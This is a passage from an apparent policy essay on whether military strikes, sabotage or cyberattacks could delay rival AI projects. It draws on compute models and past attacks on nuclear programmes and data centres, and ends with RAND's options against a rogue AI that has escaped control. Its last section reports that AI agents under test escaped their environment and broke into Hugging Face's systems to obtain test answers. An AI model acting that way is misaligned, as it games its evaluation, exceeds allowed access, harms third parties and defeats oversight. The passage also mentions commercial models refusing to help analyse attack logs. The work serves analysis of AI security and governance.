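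Research on enforcing AI agreements describes the same problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a country with AI that can automate AI research might break out of an agreement very quickly, even with limited compute. Governments might therefore have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones, which would be hard to verify. Forethought's *Plan A's Problem with Dry Tinder* considers an arrangement in which states destroy the compute of anyone who breaks the rules. If detecting a violation takes days, the violator may have time to copy its weights and algorithms elsewhere before the missiles arrive, and would then start rebuilding with a decisive lead.

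### What the defender can seize

A government can also respond to an attack by taking compute from other companies. In the model, the government gives 90% of the surviving chips and of all later additions to the leading laboratory, which uses them only for AI research and development. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike.

For example, suppose that a country has 100 units of compute and its leading laboratory has 25 of them. In the model, such a laboratory uses 37 per cent of its compute to serve customers, which would leave about 16 units for research. An attack that destroyed 90 per cent of everything would reduce those 16 to 1.6. But if the government then gave the laboratory nine-tenths of the country's 10 surviving units, it would have 9 for research, a loss of a little over 40 per cent rather than 90 per cent.

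With these numbers, an attack that destroyed less than about 82 per cent of the country's compute would leave the laboratory with more compute for research than before. An attack only on chip factories could backfire even more, because it would leave all the existing data centres standing. The strike model paper suggests that China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI, but alarm Washington into giving the leading American laboratory more compute than it would otherwise have had.

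The calculation leaves out some problems with a seizure. Other companies would lose their AI services, and chips spread over many sites may be hard to combine for one large training run. Zakaria thinks slow connections probably prevent Chinese developers from using their remote compute for large-scale training, although one of his readers disputes this.

The defender can also concentrate its compute only once. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, expects China to do this even without an attack, in clusters of 100,000 or more chips, so that at least one of its laboratories can nearly match the Americans. If China has already done so when an attack comes, it will have much less compute left to seize, and the attack will do more damage. But China will also have been further ahead before the attack than if its chips had remained dispersed.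 Seizing compute therefore does the most to offset an attack in a country such as the United States, whose chips are divided among competing companies.

### Several dozen targets, or hundreds

The author conservatively estimates that an attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, across data centres and the supply chain, to cause a delay of several years. That seems far fewer than the hundreds in each country that Mazarr mentions in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

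The two figures are closer than they look. The strike model's figure is a count of sites, and a site may have several data halls, production buildings or grid connections that the attacker would have to destroy separately. Forty sites with five such parts each would make 200 aim points. Mazarr's phrase "AI-related targets" may also cover more than the largest data centres and chip factories. Destroying either number of targets would require a very large attack on a nuclear power, and the strike model's author agrees that carrying it out while keeping the conflict limited would be enormously difficult.

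The lower figure also depends on companies continuing to put most of their chips in a few huge clusters. Mazarr recommends that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure and add redundancy, all of which would make an attack harder. Even without these changes, a sustained campaign would have to hit more targets as new data centres opened.

The size of the attack also has political consequences. If a few explosions could delay superintelligence by years, an attacker might use insiders, describe the attack as limited and offer to negotiate. Dozens of missile strikes on another country's mainland would be much harder to present as limited.

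Strikes would be harder for China than for the United States, although China may have more reason to attack because it has less compute. It would have to hit more targets with armed forces that are less able to operate far from home. In the extreme case where all the compute that ChinaTalk does not assign to China is American, the United States has 86 per cent of the world's total and China has 14. If China destroyed 90 per cent of the American share, the United States would briefly have less than China, with 8.6 per cent of the original total against 14. But if both countries kept adding as many chips as they would have without the attack, with the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, then three months later the United States would have about 31 per cent of the original total and China about 18.

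China could make the damage last longer by also attacking the chip supply chain, but this would harm its own AI development, which relies heavily on imported Nvidia chips. An American counterattack might then leave it further behind than before. A nuclear-armed country with no AI industry of its own would have less to lose in this respect. The paper presenting the strike model suggests that such a country might threaten both the United States and China to gain time for negotiation.

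### Would the money and chips keep coming?

The wash-out depends on someone continuing to pay for new data centres after an attack. The strike model assumes that the government would spend whatever is needed to keep to the original schedule, since private investors and insurers would probably be frightened off.

Investors can lose a great deal even if their own data centres are not hit. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay in opening would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. An attack that destroyed power connections or made components scarce could cause similar losses across many projects at once, and investors would also have to account for the risk of another attack.

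The effect on the delay could be large. The table compares three versions of the earlier example, and in each one strikes destroy 90 per cent of the chip stock once. In the last column, investors add new chips only in proportion to those that survive, so the stock has to grow back from a tenth of its former size.

| Compute the project needs | Old schedule, 2.5-fold growth | Old schedule, 1.5-fold growth | Growth from the surviving tenth, 2.5-fold |
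| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's stock | 8 months | 19 months | 30 months |
| Three times today's stock | 3 months | 8 months | 30 months |
| Ten times today's stock | 5 weeks | 11 weeks | 30 months |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for the defender, because a government that considered superintelligence vital would be unlikely to leave reconstruction to the surviving companies. The first column is too optimistic if the attack disrupts construction or financing at all. Actual rebuilding times after past attacks are better evidence than either assumption.

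Compute growth may slow even without an attack. Epoch AI's *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times* considers what would happen if each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute added a year to the time needed for the next one. A very large cluster that simple extrapolation puts around 2030 would then arrive around 2035. Slower growth makes destroyed chips harder to replace, as the middle column shows. But Epoch AI notes that laboratories might keep expanding their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute. A laboratory could make up some of its losses this way even if the government seized nothing for it.

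### Would software keep improving?

The conclusion that strikes can only delay superintelligence depends heavily on software progress. The author expects AI that does AI research to improve algorithms too quickly for an attacker to hold the country back indefinitely.

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be* gives this expectation moderate support. It estimates a roughly 60 per cent chance that software progress will keep accelerating after AI takes over AI research. The estimate depends on r, which measures how strongly software improves in response to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought's median is 1.2, but its range is 0.4 to 3.6. In the other 40 per cent or so of cases, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI researchers' ability to find them, and a country short of chips could remain stuck for much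 longer than the strike model suggests.

Forethought also estimates that, after full automation, software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before reaching its limits, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. An attacker who stopped all new chip production could therefore still face a rival whose existing chips became more useful every month.

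If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will emerge gradually, attacks might cause longer delays than the model indicates, but states would also have less reason to launch them.

The strike model's delays could be too long or too short, depending on how its author handled the sudden loss of chips. In its standard form, the AI Futures Model multiplies all the computation ever used for training by the present efficiency of software. *How Slower Does Takeoff Go with 10 Less Compute* explains why this works badly for a sudden cut. Removing nine-tenths of all past training from the calculation makes the delay too long, because a company that loses its chips can still keep its trained models. Leaving past training untouched makes the delay too short, because the calculation then applies each new algorithm to old training runs without counting the computation needed to redo them.

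### Attacks on things other than compute

The strike model covers only the physical destruction of compute, so it cannot be used to judge how well cyberattacks, economic pressure or attacks on an AI project's staff would work. Its author thinks milder measures might still deter, but does not estimate their effect. One weakness of cyberattacks is that each one reveals a flaw the defender can then repair.

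Some other measures could slow the replacement of lost chips. *AI Sovereignty* describes how a rival might use propaganda to strengthen local opposition to data centres and to the electricity and water projects that supply them. If residents or regulators then blocked construction, the country would add chips more slowly and take longer to recover from any physical damage.

An attacker could also try to make a developer distrust its own system. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. American officials might then hesitate to use the AI for sensitive military work, even though every chip still worked. A quantitative model that measures delay by compute destroyed would show no delay.

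## What past attacks on nuclear programmes and data centres achieved

The strike model assumes that an attacked government would rebuild on schedule and does not cover how the attack might change that government's aims. Past attacks on nuclear programmes provide evidence on both points. Since 1942, governments have used commandos, bombs and malware against such programmes, usually to delay a weapon the target had not yet built. Most proposed attacks on AI projects have a similar purpose.

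### Iraq's reactor and the secret programme that followed

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-supplied research reactor at Osirak in Iraq before it began operating. The raid lasted less than two minutes and, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Other governments condemned it almost unanimously, but the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* says people soon came to see it as proof that force could stop a weapons programme without harmful consequences for the attacker. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as many as 15 years.

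In 2005 the political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the raid on the Osiraq reactor had not substantially delayed Iraq's nuclear programme. He first argued that the reactor could have made little plutonium. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, and estimates of the reactor's yearly output varied widely.

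| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more doubtful, and thought that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

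Evading inspection would also have been hard. French technicians worked at the reactor constantly and filed daily reports. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraqi staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used more fuel than normal research required. France supplied the fuel, so Reiter expects it would have noticed and cut off the supply.

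After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty so that international inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while weapons work continued elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught Iraqi engineers to disperse their buildings, hide heat sources and fit walls that would blow out in an explosion but leave the structure standing for quick repair.

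In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack on Osirak set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. An article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife College quotes her describing Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized".

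Reiter appears to contradict her when he writes that in December 1979, well before the raid, Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. His source is weak. It is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist. Saddam's son-in-law, after defecting, called Hamza a "professional liar", and Hamza's former co-author decided that he had begun to exaggerate. But Saddam had boasted in 1975 that buying the reactors was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". He clearly wanted a bomb before 1981, but had probably not organised a serious attempt to make one.

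Jeremy Tamsett makes the best defence of the raid that Reiter knows of. He argues that Iraq lost its means of making plutonium, had to enrich uranium instead, and had not mastered enrichment by 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett's estimate of the reactor's output, 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, is about three times even the Israeli estimate. He also thinks Tamsett underrates Iraq's progress with uranium. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that separates the useful form of uranium by spinning it, and Jafar expected to have 1,000 by 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimates that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year by 1997.

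By 1991, Iraqi designers had still not worked out how to build the explosive parts of a bomb, which they would have needed for a plutonium bomb as well as a uranium one. So Iraq would probably have had no weapon that year whether or not Israel had attacked. Before the raid, Iraq had a reactor under constant foreign observation, but ten years later it had a much larger project that outsiders could not see.

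The 1991 Gulf War interrupted that project, and the inspections and sanctions that followed prevented Iraq from resuming it. Israeli planners could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait and lose to an American-led coalition. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains that Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, uses Osirak as an example of a "preventive war paradox", in which an attack succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less secure in the long term. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* is more favourable, concluding that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear development, but it agrees that Saddam kept seeking a bomb.

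Israel had tried covert methods first. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulon, damaging the reactor cores before delivery. They may also have murdered an Egyptian and two Iraqi engineers who worked on the programme. None of this stopped the reactor, and Israel sent bombers two years later. Supporters of MAIM hope that small acts of sabotage will lead to negotiations, but in this case a larger attack followed instead.

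### Syria's reactor

Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007 is a better argument for force. Syria was building the reactor in secret with North Korean help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, has now confirmed that the site was a nuclear reactor, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that a reactor of this type could quickly produce material for weapons (Murphy, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). He described it as "almost completed" (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026). Unlike Iraq, Syria had no French technicians on site who might have caught it misusing the reactor.

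Syria did not respond to the bombing of its reactor as Iraq had. Al-Monitor's list of the IAEA's other finds includes a fuel factory and a storage site, but no replacement reactor. WGBH's *Israel acknowledges having bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* (2018) notes that Syria also did not retaliate militarily.

Secrecy may have helped Israel avoid retaliation for its 2007 attack on Syria, which it did not admit to until 2018. Documents described in DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* indicate that Israeli officials kept quiet because they feared that Syria would retaliate and start a war. The Syrian government denied that it had been building a reactor, so it had little reason to draw attention to the loss. President George W. Bush had refused an Israeli request for the United States to bomb the site. Fuhrmann quotes him as explaining that an unannounced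 attack on a sovereign country "would create severe blowback".

A state that sabotaged an AI project could not count on the same silence from its target. A company that lost a large data centre would have customers, investors and insurers asking what had happened, and its government would have no illegal project to conceal. The victim could more easily keep quiet about a cyberattack that spoiled a training run.

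The bombing also left uranium behind in Syria. IAEA investigators recently found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, mostly as reactor fuel. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) records that the Islamic State group took control of the bombed site in 2015, and that the location of an alleged 50 tonnes of uranium was unknown from then on. Natural uranium cannot make a nuclear explosion without further processing, so this was much less dangerous than a working reactor under the group's control would have been. The raid therefore had a benefit that nobody could have predicted in 2007.

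### Sixteen attacks compared

One failure to stop a programme and one success are too few cases to establish what usually happens. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting cases after the Syrian raid. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) describes their dataset of all attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941 and all known cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it. In a 2011 comparison of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, some in peacetime and others during wars, they asked whether each had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb.

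Peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes caused modest delays. Wartime attacks achieved less because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American bombs heavily damaged some Iraqi plants, but many bombs missed, and some facilities escaped because American planners did not know they existed.

Fuhrmann and Kreps find that an attacker is helped when the target's nuclear programme is concentrated in one place, as in Iraq and Syria, or depends on a foreign supplier. Iraq depended on France, which refused to help its nuclear programme after the raid. Reiter is less sure that France acted because of the attack, since a president who wanted tighter export controls had taken office the month before. Attacks also worked better when they came well before the target was close to having a bomb, but the attacker's legal case is weakest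 then because no threat is imminent.

In the strike model, too, early attacks cause the longest delays. The agreement between two such different methods is reassuring, although the reasons differ. An early attack on a nuclear programme works because the country has only one important site and little experience. In the AI model, it works mainly because the country has not yet acquired most of the chips it will use.

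Sixteen cases provide only limited evidence. Several of the wartime attacks hit the same plants, and only two of the attacks up to 2007, both by Israel, came in peacetime. Governments are also more likely to attack when they expect to succeed with consequences they can bear, so the average result of past attacks probably overstates how effective force would be against a harder target.

The attacks that never took place are particularly relevant to rivalry between the United States and China. President Kennedy seriously considered destroying China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, with options that included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons, but neither country attacked. India approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. In Fuhrmann's history,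 the only attempt to hit a nuclear-armed state's facilities is Iraq's firing of Scud missiles at the Israeli reactor at Dimona in 1991, and they landed nowhere near it. There is therefore no example of a state destroying part of a nuclear power's programme and escaping retaliation. Air strikes on American or Chinese data centres would be a kind of attack that governments have so far avoided.

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, offers the hypothesis that a country's reaction to an attack depends on how advanced its nuclear programme is. A country with only a small programme may decide that rebuilding would cost too much. A country that can already make its own nuclear material may instead speed up its programme, because it has spent a great deal, has powerful officials whose careers depend on the programme, and knows how to replace what it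 lost. Countries in between could react either way. Braut-Hegghammer presents this as plausible, not proven. In 2011 she named Iran as a country that an attack might push into building a bomb.

### Iran, from malicious software to war

Most outside experts say the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz before the worm was discovered in 2010. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while operators saw normal readings on their screens. Most of the centrifuges it could have reached probably escaped damage.

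Jon Lindsay, then a researcher at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, argues from the facts of Stuxnet that cyberattacks add a little to the power strong states already have over weak ones. Many people had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, that weak countries could now harm strong ones cheaply and anonymously. Lindsay argues that attacks are harder and defence is easier than people generally assume, because turning malicious software into a weapon that damages a particular machine is complicated. He also argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, because an attacker who fears open war has reason to choose something less provocative.

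Lindsay's last point partly supports MAIM. The United States and China deter each other from open war, so if either wanted to disrupt the other's AI, it would probably begin with software. But his first two points suggest that the effect would be small. The attackers at Natanz only had to break one known type of machine, in a country much weaker than the United States. American and Chinese AI developers use varied systems, change them often and employ some of the best software engineers in the world. Iran also continued to enrich uranium after Stuxnet, which is why later attacks on its programme used bombs.

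Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and American aircraft joined on 21 June. Estimates of the delay differed from the start. An early US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put it at less than six months, according to *Military force may have delayed Iran's nuclear ambitions*. Three months later, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) put it at several months to a few years at best.

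Estimates of the delay may differ partly because analysts measured different things. Iran would need longer to restore all its centrifuge halls than to make a single bomb. How soon it could make a bomb depends heavily on the uranium it had already enriched, which Grossi said Iran might have moved. The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2025) adds that bombs could not destroy what Iranian scientists had learned, and that Iran could rebuild more quickly by using its more efficient centrifuges.

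Fuhrmann and Kreps had predicted most of this in 2012. They expected an attack on Iran to accomplish little, because Iran had spread its facilities out, might have secret ones and had enough experts to rebuild without foreign help. They also thought an attack was less likely than the news coverage suggested, partly because Iran had no history of direct war with either Israel or the United States, but one came 13 years later. Leaders may therefore order an attack even when past attacks give them good reason to expect only a short delay. This somewhat weakens the argument that nobody would carry out the threats on which MAIM depends.

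Iran had hoped that being close to a bomb would protect it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a study published in June 2026, calls this strategy a failure because using the nuclear programme as a threat risked provoking the attack Iran wanted to avoid. A government close to building superintelligence could be in a similar position, with a project alarming enough to attract an attack but not yet able to repel one. It might slow down, but it might also hide its progress or rush to finish, either of which would make the race harder to control.

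Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 strikes, 19FortyFive reports. Foreign governments then had less information about what remained of the nuclear programme, much as they had in Iraq after 1981. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, in a much wider campaign. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) reports that the targets included Iran's leaders, its armed forces, and nuclear sites that had survived the earlier bombing or been only partly damaged. It identifies protests inside Iran as the immediate opening for the attack, although the nuclear programme soon became prominent in the public justification. The second campaign therefore had aims beyond finishing the first. But the delay gained in June 2025 had not settled the dispute over the programme, since the attackers returned within nine months.

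Braut-Hegghammer feared that Iran would respond to the first strikes by rushing to build a bomb. Nobody can now tell whether it would have, because a war intervened, as one had in Iraq.

### Drones against Amazon's data centres

Iran responded to the new campaign with missiles and drones against targets around the Gulf. On the afternoon of 1 March 2026, local time, Amazon reported that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and caused "sparks and fire" (404 Media, *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*). Firefighters shut off the mains power and the generators. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon had acknowledged that drones "directly struck" two of its buildings in the Emirates.

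Accounts of the third site, in Bahrain, differ. Amazon said a drone struck near the building and damaged infrastructure, whereas *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* counts the site among at least three data centres that Iran hit. The difference affects what one can infer about Iran's intentions, because a drone that exploded nearby could have missed the data centre or been aimed at something else.

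The worst consequence came from losing two data centres at once. Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. Amazon has three zones in the Emirates, and two were "significantly impaired", according to a company statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The third kept running, but some of its services had trouble because they relied on the other two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans failed because they rely on moving work between zones, and that customers were responsible for arranging their own backups further away.

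Such plans work well against accidents because accidents rarely happen in two places at once. If each zone had a one in 1,000 chance of a disabling fire in any week (an invented figure), and the fires were unrelated, the chance of losing at least two of the three zones in the same week would be about three in a million. An attacker with enough drones can choose to hit two zones on the same day, so this calculation does not apply to attacks.

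404 Media initially counted around 60 Amazon services out of action, and Cybersecurity News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* later put the number above 109. Many businesses can depend on a single one of these technical services. The public noticed failures in banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. Customers spent days moving their work elsewhere, while Amazon warned that repairs would take much longer. A company with a distant backup might have lost a few days, but any company whose only records were at the two sites Amazon could not restore lost them permanently.

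The attacks showed that drones can put expensive, well-run data centres out of service without destroying the computers. They also showed that an attack on one kind of technology can bring retaliation against another, in countries that may not have taken part in the original attack. Iran followed the drone strikes with threats against data centres throughout the region. A government planning to bomb a rival's AI project would have to consider the risk to its allies' data centres as well as its own.

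Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres reveal little about whether force could stop frontier AI. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes, not trying to delay a model, and the reports describe damage to ordinary cloud services, not to a frontier training run. The closest link to frontier AI is that the American military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. It did not disclose whether the attacks interfered with that use. Even if they had, Amazon could run the finished model in another region while the developer continued its research in the United States.

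### How far the comparison with AI holds

The raids on Iraq and Syria each destroyed what Fuhrmann calls a chokepoint, a single facility on which the rest of the programme depended. No single data centre is as important to AI as those facilities were to the nuclear programmes. The nearest equivalent is the small group of factories that make the most advanced chips, many of them in Taiwan.

The Allied attacks on the heavy-water plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway, may be a better guide to attacking Taiwan's chip factories than either Israeli raid. During the Second World War, the Allies believed the plant was the main chokepoint of the German nuclear programme. A commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943, aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant but set back production by only a few months. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water and equipment out in 1944, saboteurs sank the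 ferry. The Allies eventually denied Germany the material, but only after repeated attacks over more than a year. Few people outside the German programme needed heavy water from Vemork, whereas companies everywhere, including in the attacker's own country, depend on chips from Taiwan.

Another difference is that a developer can copy its model's weights and keep them in several countries at once. Destroying one copy does not stop the developer from using the model if it still has another copy and chips to run it on. Iran may have saved its enriched uranium by moving it, but it could not copy the uranium, so an attacker who finds the new hiding place can attack again.

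No attack on a nuclear programme has eliminated the knowledge behind it, and AI knowledge is much more widely shared. Iraq's programme depended so much on the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar that Saddam Hussein put him back to work on it after imprisoning him. AI companies employ many researchers, who have published much of the field's basic work and often worked for more than one company. Killing or frightening a few researchers would therefore probably delay AI development less than it would delay a small nuclear programme.

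AI is in some ways an easier target than a nuclear programme. Iran kept an enrichment plant near Qom secret until 2009, but a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is visible from space. In 1991, planners missed Iraqi nuclear sites because they did not know about them, and a modern attacker would be less likely to miss the largest clusters. China also depends on foreign chips, much as Iraq depended on a French reactor, but the United States can exploit that dependence through export controls without bombing anything.

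Attacks on data centres would also harm more bystanders for each month of delay than the strikes on the Osirak and al-Kibar reactors did. Neither reactor was operating yet, so nobody relied on them. An AI data centre may serve hospitals, banks and shops while also training a model. The Gulf attacks disrupted daily life over a wide area, and nobody has reported that they delayed frontier AI.

The Iraqi case may be most relevant because it suggests that an attack can strengthen a government's motive to build what the attacker wants to prevent. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, Iraq's government wanted a nuclear weapon but had not organised itself to build one until Israel's attack made it do so. According to Stokes, the Chinese government is increasingly interested in AGI but has not made it a guiding goal. If he is right, an American strike could give Chinese leaders a reason to commit to building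 AGI, as Saddam committed to building a nuclear weapon. They would have far more money and many more scientists than he did, and they already have nuclear weapons.

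## Force against an AI system that has escaped control

Israel and the United States attacked nuclear programmes that governments ran and could have chosen to give up. An AI system running outside its operators' control may have no government behind it, which would leave an attacker with nobody to deter. It may also be running in many places at once, so there would be no single building to hit.

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines an extreme version of this problem. He assumes the system has spread around the world or soon will, can survive without human maintenance, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the American government. He considers only methods the United States could use alone, at short notice and worldwide. He leaves out air strikes on data centres and power supplies because,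 on a first look, he thought they would be hard to carry out worldwide. The three options he assesses are an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet and the use of other AI systems.

### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse. Wires and antennas pick up sudden high voltages from the pulse, which can destroy the electronics connected to them. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to ruin many small components.

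Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce it to about a tenth, so the same antenna indoors would pick up only 50 volts. Large computing facilities may be especially well shielded by their design and materials. Vermeer sees no practical way to learn how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. The attack might do more harm to the power grid, which would cut off electricity to people as well as to the AI.

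A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that the United States would need 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of its mainland, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. It would also have to space them out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses. These figures cast some doubt on the widespread damage that Delaney expects from such explosions.

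Even a successful attack might help the AI. If the system had backups or shielded robots, it could recover while people struggled without power, telephones or computers. The attack would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer thinks the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to all hold, particularly if the attack had to be worldwide. If authorities knew where the system was running, he would prefer that they cut power to a group of data centres or a region.

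### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to more computers and coordinating its copies. It would not remove the AI from computers it had already reached.

No single organisation can switch the internet off. If the largest network companies all stopped telling other networks how to reach them, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably based outside the United States, and the American government would need to control almost all of them at once.

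Vermeer thinks the domain name system might be an easier target. This system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and it depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day after a shutdown. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. People rely on the names much more than software does, so a shutdown could hinder people more than it hinders the AI.

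Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points, where networks connect to one another, along with important groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most internet traffic. The rest would take other routes, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links.

Slowing the traffic could still be useful. If a model's weights took up one terabyte, sending them would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed. The delay would help only if people used it to find and delete the existing copies, and they would have to coordinate that work over the same damaged network.

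Causing the delay would seriously hurt civilians, because payments, traffic control, emergency services and the equipment that runs factories and utilities all depend on the internet to some extent. Vermeer expects massive economic harm unless governments have prepared these services to work offline.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer also considers two kinds of software that could pursue a rogue AI from computer to computer. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers that the AI had taken over and use up the machines' processing power. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue system.

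Neither the vermin nor the hunter exists yet, and both could do harm. Vermin that spread widely could slow down the computers of hospitals and businesses. Their designers could include a way to switch them off afterwards, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it to defend itself. A hunter would need enough independence to defeat a capable opponent, and its operators might lose control of it too. Its main advantage is that its operators could run it in large data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

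Vermeer thinks AI tools that hunt the rogue system are more likely to work than an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse and would do less damage to civilian infrastructure, although he calls them highly speculative. The options could also interfere with one another. A hunting tool needs a working network to reach its target, so an early internet shutdown could stop it from getting there, and a pulse could damage the data centres it runs in. Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then restricting the internet to stop the rogue system from spreading again, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. This order reduces the interference, but he warns that even all three together might fail. He concludes that governments should plan a joint response before a crisis and, above all, prevent one.

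### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. They did so to obtain the answers to the test. AI agents are systems that can carry out a series of actions without step-by-step instructions. The test measured the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with some of their usual safeguards reduced (OpenAI, 2026).

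Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that staff closed the weaknesses the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. They found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the models and data the public uses.

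These measures ended the intrusion before Hugging Face knew who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. It then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

OpenAI also paused many other internal uses of its frontier models, including research runs in which the models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. In August it announced a two-week pause in training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this pause and new security rules. The pause could help prevent another escape, but Hugging Face had already stopped this one.

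Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI expects its new controls to increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20 per cent. These costs are considerable, but far too small for the incident to count as a loss of control in the strict sense.

The incident gives some support for using AI against AI. Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and did in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own computers, and it now advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an attack. The AI only detected and analysed the intrusion, which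 is much less ambitious than releasing a hunter AI.

### Whether force would have helped

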